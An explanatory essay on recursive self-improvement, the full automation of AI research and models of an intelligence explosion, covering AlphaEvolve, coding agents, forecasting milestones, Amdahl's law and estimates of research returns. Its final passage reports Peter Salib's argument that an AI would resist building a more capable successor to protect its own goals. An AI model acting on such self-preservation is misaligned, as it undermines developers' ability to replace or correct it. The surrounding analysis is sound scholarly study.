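Training on AI-generated data is harder to classify. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training on the games. Each stronger version produced better games for the next to train on, until the program surpassed every human player. AlphaZero meets all three conditions if they are read literally, although nobody thinks it should have been illegal. It would fail the stricter test of compounding because its learning procedure never changed. Its abilities were also confined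 to board games, so a legal definition would have to say what range of abilities the loop must improve. Language models can also learn from their own output. A method called STaR trains a model on the explanations it wrote that led to correct answers. But people design that method, and Genewein and colleagues warn that training today's systems on model-generated data can also make them worse.

In an informal experiment as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train from scratch the largest language model it could. The AI did so from that single request. When asked to improve the model, it tested various changes, with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so the self-improvement went no further. Conitzer attributes this largely to limited compute, and expects that the AI used inside AI companies already works with far more.

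AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving computer programs, is a clearer instance of AI speeding up its own development. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's improved method of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the design of Google's AI chips, called TPUs (Google DeepMind, 2026).

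So Gemini has helped to train Gemini, but the compounding is slight. Ten successive savings of 1 per cent would reduce training time by a little under 10 per cent, which is worth a lot of money to Google but would not speed up research much. Compounding would be strong only if each saving also made the next one larger or quicker to find.

AlphaEvolve also still needs people. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer must first supply instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. Preparing these can be most of the difficulty. In the mathematical projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes, experts spent many months working out how to pose problems so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions.

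Coding agents are the most important case in 2026. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so it clearly contributes. There is also evidence of compounding. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Each model may have improved because of more chips or better human ideas rather than its predecessor's help, but METR, an independent evaluator, has estimated the size of that help. As Salvaggio recounts, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Amodei's September claim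 is therefore reasonable if RSI means contribution and compounding, but wrong if RSI also requires autonomy, because people still set the goals.

### Automation and intelligence explosions

Automation concerns who does the work, so a laboratory could hand every task to AI without its improvements compounding. This could happen if its AI systems had run out of useful ideas and each new model was no better at research than the last. Improvements can also compound while people remain in charge. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does much of the development work and the gains build on each other, while humans still set directions and judge results.

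Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) amounts to an intelligence explosion depends on how fast progress goes. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model helps to build the next one sooner, in 11 months, then 10.5, then 10.25. Each model contributes more than the one before, but the interval never falls below 10 months. If each model instead halves the interval, the models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years, provided that nothing else slowed them down. Both cases are RSI, but only the second is an intelligence explosion. Which one occurs depends on whether the growth in research labour more than offsets diminishing returns.

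Writers often compare RSI to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows exponentially once each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. Turchin objects that neutrons are physical things that multiply, whereas intelligence is a measure, and someone has to test each new version to learn whether it is better. Confirming that a chess program has improved by 1 per cent takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. A model built to do AI research could take much longer to test, because part of the evidence would be the quality of the model it built.

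## Full automation of AI research: the criterion and its degrees

In the sense used so far, AI research is fully automated once AI can do every research task at least as well and as cheaply as people can. The phrase can also refer to weaker or stronger conditions, some of which could be met years before others.

### What the phrase can mean

The word "can" refers to an ability, which a company may have without using. Its managers might keep researchers on because they distrust the AI or because the law requires it. Another company might hand over every task too early and accept worse research in exchange for a smaller payroll. Under the definition above, only the first company has reached full automation, even though the second no longer employs human researchers.

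People also disagree about how much of the work AI has to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They borrowed the term from Daniel Eth, who had used it for systems that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at the leading companies, and deliberately widened it to avoid steering participants towards one scenario. Coding agents already meet the wider definition. On Eth's narrower definition, Epoch AI still answered "Not yet" in October 2026 to the question of whether AI could automate AI R&D.

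Even an AI that could do every task separately might not be able to do the whole job. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes a software company that lost its largest customer while struggling to find new ones. After months of discussion, its leaders decided to build the business around what had been a minor detail of the original product, and spent several years doing so. A list of the company's tasks could easily have omitted that decision. A list for AI research should therefore include choosing what to work on, as the seven stages do.

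Experts' forecasts also change with the wording. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at "every possible task" and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. An AI that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

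Cost matters because a company will keep its researchers if replacing one of them with AI costs several salaries in compute. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* includes cost in its measure by giving the AI a compute budget equal to the employees' total salaries. AI speeds up research labour five times if, on that budget, it is worth as much to the company as having its employees run five times faster. If the definition of full automation set no limit on cost, AI would meet it earlier but have less effect, since the company could afford few copies.

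Full automation of AI research does not have to include making chips. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes chip factories, the machines inside them and the power plants that supply them. Production requires robots and many physical skills, and Cotra expects AI to master it later than research. A company could automate all its software research while buying chips from factories staffed by people.

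### Removing the staff

Cotra's own definition avoids task lists. It counts AI R&D as fully automated once the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. Cotra calls the figure arbitrary, and places it among three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without any people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people.
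- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. In the same post, Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached adequacy either, because agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra added that the first adequate systems would be hard to recognise, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

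The 25 per cent test falls somewhat beyond parity. People may still be better at important tasks when it is met, so the test is weaker than full automation as defined here. If AI is at least as good and as cheap at every task, removing the people would not set research back, which is the threshold of supremacy. Cotra expected the move from parity to supremacy to take about a year.

Asking what would happen without people does not require a complete list of tasks. If a task is unnecessary, progress continues without it. But no company will dismiss its research staff to find out, so the answer has to be an estimate.

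### Epoch AI's scale

Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each of sixty-odd research tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. The right-hand column applies the scale to an invented case of one of these tasks, monitoring training runs.

| Level | What AI does | A training run begins to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault |
| 1. Marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up or polishing text | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
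| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI picks out suspicious log entries, and the engineer checks them and writes the repair |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI drafts three repairs, and the engineer chooses one and fits it in |
| 4. Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to get the run working again, then approves the restart |
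| 5. Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

The 26 per cent of Anthropic's research that Claude was leading in August 2026 is work at level 4.

The ratings apply to single tasks, and averaging them can mislead. A laboratory with 59 tasks at level 5 and one at level 0 averages about 4.9, as does one with 54 tasks at level 5 and six at level 4. If the level 0 task is deciding what to train, the first laboratory would stop without people, whereas the second might lose only some approvals.

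Even a rating of 5 on every task would not establish full automation, because the scale measures human involvement, not quality or cost. AI could do a task alone but badly. A company might also choose to leave some tasks at level 4, although its AI could do them unaided. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective, and that anyone using them to predict an intelligence explosion would need to know which tasks AI must automate to cause one.

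### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead divided automation by the kind of worker that AI could replace. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the scenario's milestones, assuming that the first would arrive in March 2027 and estimating when the others would follow.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
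| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best AI researcher does | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best professional | 2,000 | April 2028 |

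A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI produces as much software progress as five weeks without it. An AI counted as "vastly better" if its lead over the best person was twice the best person's lead over the median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure of the dates, and their 80 per cent range for artificial superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

AI research is fully automated at the superhuman AI researcher milestone, but the 2025 definition required much more than matching human researchers. The company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human researcher there. For the superhuman coder, running the agents could take no more than 5 per cent of the company's compute.

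In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, dropped the 30-fold requirements. An "Automated Coder" now only had to replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher also had to match the best researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group moved its forecast for the old superhuman coder to about 2032, three to five years later than before. The biggest reason was that its earlier model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. That model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug.

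Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2, thought the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. The inputs are uncertain because the estimates draw partly on staff surveys, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

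In the latest and largest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They revised their forecasts because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress.

The description of the milestone had also changed. It is now roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. A company could prefer the AI and still get much better results by keeping some people, so the 2027 forecast could come true before AI matches people at every task.

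### Why the last few per cent matter

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only five times faster, because the rest of the work, such as waiting for experiments and discussing results, would continue at nearly its old pace.

Suppose a piece of research takes 100 days and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If AI does those tasks instantly, the research still takes ten days, so it goes ten times faster. In general, if a share *s* of research time becomes instant:

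maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI instead does those tasks *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k). This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when part of it is sped up.

| Share of research time automated | Speed-up if those tasks become instant | Speed-up if they go 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
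| 80% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100% | No limit | 100 |

Each time the remaining share of the work halves, the limit on the speed-up doubles. Automating the first half of the work therefore doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 98 per cent to 99, which raises the limit from 50 to 100. A definition that required AI to do "nearly all" of the work could cover one laboratory whose limit is 10 and another whose limit is 100. Near full automation, a small error in measuring the automated share can also produce a large error in the limit. If an auditor puts that share at 98 per cent, give or take one point, the limit could be anywhere from 33 to 100.

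AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law to argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would yield only a small overall gain. This is true if the bottlenecks make up a substantial share of the work. If they make up only 1 per cent, the same speed-up makes research about 50 times faster.

The "no limit" in the last row applies only if *s* covers all research time, including time spent waiting for chips. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments to run, automating every human task makes research at most five times faster until the experiments speed up. Full automation of the labour could therefore produce only a modest speed-up, and how far compute limits progress is an empirical question.

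The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. Suppose that six of the ten remaining days went on meetings and memos to coordinate staff. If AI systems could do without these, four days would remain and the speed-up would be 25-fold. New tasks would reduce the speed-up. If staff spent five extra days checking the AI's work, for example, the research would take 15 days and the speed-up would be less than sevenfold.

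A company can also replace a slow task with another. If choosing the best of ten experiments takes a person a week, AI might run all ten instead, given enough compute. The AI Futures Project expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs more labour and less compute. Better judgement also speeds up progress, because a researcher who picks more fruitful experiments needs fewer of them, and the formula does not capture this effect.

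The share *s* also has to be based on how people spent their time before automation. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In a laboratory that has automated 99 per cent of the old work, staff would still spend their whole day on the remaining 1 per cent, so a survey of their working hours would be a poor measure of how much AI had taken over.

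### Approval within seconds

A laboratory's AI might make a thousand research decisions a day, each of which a staff member must approve. At five seconds per decision, one person could review them all in under an hour and a half. On Epoch AI's scale, the work might be at level 4, because a person approves it, or at level 5, because human involvement is so slight.

The definition of full automation gives a clearer answer, because it depends on whether the work needs the approver. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post makes a comparison with chess, where a person teamed with a computer can draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move. Cotra calls that person "pure deadweight". If the laboratory's approver never changes anything and the AI is as good and as cheap as people at everything else, research there is fully automated.

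Speed alone, however, does not show that an approver contributes nothing. An experienced researcher might refuse one proposal in a thousand, and that refusal might prevent a wasted three-month training run. The approver would then be contributing to progress, and the laboratory would still need people. Someone might also stop a run because it is dangerous, which would do nothing for technical progress but could matter far more. A test based only on whether progress would slow without people would wrongly count that person as unnecessary.

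Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would examine the approvers directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a doctoral oral examination. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The concern is already practical. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Such an audit would expose approvers who do not understand what they approve, but it would not settle whether research is fully automated, since a person can understand a decision and still be unnecessary to it.

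### People kept only because the law requires them

Suppose a statute requires people to choose research questions and interpret results, and a laboratory complies even though its AI would do both better and more cheaply. The laboratory has reached full automation if that means AI *can* do every task, but if it means AI *does* every task, the laboratory cannot reach it while obeying the law. In Cotra's terms, it has reached supremacy, because removing the people would speed up its research.

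The capability reading is more informative here, because only the statute keeps people in the work. If legislators repealed it, or the company moved its research abroad, the laboratory could do without people almost at once. A regulator who tracked only what AI was doing would see steady human involvement, then a sudden drop. Companies would have a strong motive to make the change. One academic interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans".

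Until then, the work required of people would limit how fast research could go. If choosing questions and interpreting results took 10 per cent of research time before automation, and people continue to take as long over them, research can go at most ten times faster. This limit would almost disappear if AI drafted every choice and staff only signed off on it.

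## From full automation to superintelligence: the argument premise by premise

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion, since it could design better machines than people can. The current version of the argument begins with the full automation of AI research and reaches superintelligence through four premises:

1. Automation multiplies the labour available for AI research.
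2. The resulting improvements add AI labour faster than further improvements become harder to find.
3. Limits on compute and data, slow training runs and hard-to-automate tasks do not stop the process.
4. The process continues until AI is superintelligent.

The first premise has good support. The evidence on the second and third is mixed. The fourth is the weakest, because researchers have modelled how AI could become cheaper and more numerous, but not how it would come to exceed people at nearly everything.

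### Millions of AI researchers

Chan and colleagues made the fullest recent case for the argument in September 2026. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

One estimate of the size of an automated workforce comes from dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a company's chips can generate in a day by the number that an AI generates in a day of research. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do 20 million working days of research every day, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million.

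The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would switch all the chips that now serve its customers to research. Even if each assumption is too generous by a factor of ten, the central estimate would still be 200,000 AI researchers. OpenAI has also begun to shift chips toward running AI for research. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

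Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that standard economic models assume that enough researchers can make up for any lack of skill. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection is a good one when AI researchers are mediocre, but it matters less after full automation, when each AI is by definition at least as good as the people it replaces.

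### When growth outruns diminishing returns

Extra researchers speed up progress, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner. Economists describe the balance between these effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

A is the level of software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent *a* measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

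After full automation, AI supplies the labour. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A, and leaving out constants, gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × A^a = A^(1+a−b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = A^(a−b)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if *a* is greater than *b*, which means that the returns to research effort, r = *a*/*b*, are above 1. Software improves at a constant percentage rate when r equals 1. When r is below 1, it keeps improving, but the percentage rate falls.

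Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure for the time better software currently takes to double training efficiency.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.48, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
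| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 6.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 9.5 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 26 months | 67 months |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 35 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. No real process can reach it, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

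The second case is less reassuring than it looks, because the table leaves out the jump in labour when research is automated. If a company's research labour suddenly rose 1,000-fold, progress would at first be about 28 times faster (1,000 to the power of 0.48). It would then slow down, but in this model software would have to become a trillion times better before the pace returned to its original level. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump, but research could become much faster even if r is below 1, unless something outside the equation, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, prevents it.

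### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires a history of how much research people did and how much software improved as a result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses counts of published papers as a measure of research and compares them with estimates of software progress in three fields of AI. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in every field.

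The estimates are highly uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. An earlier study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r at 0.83.

The data could also be biased in ways these intervals do not cover. Papers on language models leave out ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" taken from work on computer vision. Companies were also buying far more chips during these years, so some gains attributed to software may have needed the extra compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates exclude improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low.

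Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This timing is also open to question, because it relies on averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures, an *a* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01. An *a* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic.

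The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, while r depends only on their ratio. Chan and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 1.4 and a difference of 0.39. In the first case in the table, r is slightly higher, at 1.5, but the difference is only 0.2, and a tenfold acceleration takes about 31 months. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore less certain than the estimate that r exceeds 1.

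Tadepalli's estimate of r is lower because it uses a different measure of software. Earlier studies measured the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli relied mainly on how quickly that second amount had fallen for models reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, and combined this with three estimates based on training. Efficiency grew only slightly faster than research staff, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Together, the estimates slightly favour the second premise, before any allowance for compute.

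### Compute, data, slow training runs and stubborn tasks

AI researchers need to run experiments, and if the stock of chips is fixed, more researchers have to share the same compute. The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists call labour and compute substitutes if it can, and complements if each is of little use without more of the other.

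Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the mix of staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. They got one estimate above 1 and one below 1 from the same data.

In the first version of the model, research uses compute in general. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that wages took up a smaller share of spending. Companies do this when inputs are substitutes, and the estimate was 2.58. In the second version, research uses experiments close in size to the largest models of the day. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This is what happens when companies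 have no good alternative, and the estimate was about zero, which means the inputs are nearly perfect complements.

Under the first version, an explosion is possible if returns are high enough. Under the second, it requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

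The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is central to the second version.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which a shortage of compute slows research but never stops it. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its previous value. Their highest estimate of r drops from 1.89 to 0.63, so all their estimates are then below 1.

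This would stop the acceleration from sustaining itself, but research could still become very fast. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, who has written several of the main analyses, uses one formula in which labour and compute are complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's progress would take about 12 days while that pace lasted.

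The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI might get better at this. More efficient algorithms would not be enough by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and that companies would have to release more data to settle the question.

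Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Where a program can check the results, models can learn from their own attempts instead. This partly applies to AI research, since an AI can change a training method and measure whether it helped. In biology, checking an idea may take months in a laboratory.

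The length of training runs sets another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth depends heavily on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. If every generation takes at least three months, at most eight fit into two years, and no finite improvement at each step can produce a singularity. Growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

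This still leaves room for large improvements. If each of the eight generations were three times better than the last, the final model would be more than 6,000 times better than the first. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, a possibility that many earlier models overlooked. Nobody knows how far developers could shorten the cycle by training existing models further.

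The remaining obstacle is work that AI learns to do late or never. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. They model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others, so better software speeds up work on chips and vice versa. Higher economic output then pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

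That result supports a broader claim than the third premise, because the stock of chips in the simulation can grow. It shows how an intelligence explosion that stalled for lack of compute might resume as the economy supplied more chips. But factories take years to build, so this kind of explosion would leave more time to respond than one driven by software alone.

### Acceleration without full automation, and automation without acceleration

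The argument so far begins once AI can do every research task. Several models suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues define an acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on the strength of a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

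- how much algorithms improve in response to research effort;
- how much research effort grows in response to AI capability;
- how much AI capability grows in response to better algorithms.

None of the three has to reach a particular value, and the test does not require full automation. A laboratory could pass while people still did some of the work, and a fully automated laboratory could fail if ideas had become too hard to find.

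Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point.

They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Early in that period AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true average may be lower.

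An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity had gone from twice to four times its original level over only the last four points, each of those points would have corresponded to a gain of about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is consistent with this, but does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was adding chips and staff at the same time, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such additions. As Salvaggio points out, Anthropic also commissioned METR's report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

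In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, but their share keeps shrinking, so the ceiling on the overall speed-up, 1/(1−s), keeps rising. To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

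An explosion in this model requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and its running costs to fall fast enough. Each condition has a measure of returns that must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs, so running costs are the more likely bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely.

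Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by borrowing from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev calculates a comparable "reproduction number" for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = potential gain × share transmitted ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a new model could make later research 10 per cent more productive. The laboratory realises only 60 per cent of that gain, because staff have to check the AI's work and discard some of it. The same advance makes the next one 4 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, so the effect of an improvement grows from one generation to the next. If checking were slower and the laboratory realised only 30 per cent of the gain from the same AI, the number would be 0.75 and the effect would fade.

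The transition therefore need not happen at any particular level of ability, and it might be hard to notice. A laboratory with plenty of staff and chips can make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1, while one that has just passed 1 may look no different at first. The length of the development cycle also limits the pace. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers the laboratory has.

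Companies also learn from each other, so a whole industry can pass the threshold before any single company does. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined number is 1.1. Someone who measured each company separately would conclude that neither had reached the threshold.

These models are more useful as explanations than as forecasts, because Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the second of their three numbers. But the models show how self-sustaining acceleration could come before or after full automation.

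### Whether the process reaches superintelligence

The first three premises could all hold without the process ending in superintelligence. In most of the models above, A measures efficiency. A rise in A lets a company run more AI researchers, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

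Ord replies that such a model may describe only the minimum outcome. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that were a better use of their time. Many fast copies of an expert-level system might also qualify as a superintelligence under definitions that include groups. But nobody has good data on how intelligence translates into research, or on how much research it takes to produce more intelligence.

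How far the process could go is also unknown. Returns must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that after full automation, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits, which it equates with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Six years is roughly the time between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, so even the low end would be a very large advance. These figures are assumptions, though, and the high end is ten billion times the low end.

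Cunningham and colleagues identify a more specific weakness. The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research, and mainly at the parts that a program can check. They call these capabilities "narrow", in contrast to the "broad" ones that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example because other fields lacked data. The uneven abilities of 2026 models already resemble this pattern.

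The acceleration might also come in spurts. If AI is good at improving one part of the training process but not another, the part it can't improve well will eventually limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Narrow progress could still become broad. An AI optimising benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples, and could then use it in every field. This is plausible, but it requires a particular kind of discovery, and the estimates of r don't measure how likely that discovery is. Chan and colleagues, who think the evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion, also accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains long before it becomes superhuman in general.

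### Whether AI would build its own replacement

The legal scholar Peter Salib has a different reason for expecting progress to pause. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI endangers a less capable one in the same way that it endangers people. He writes of AI "fearing" this outcome only as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

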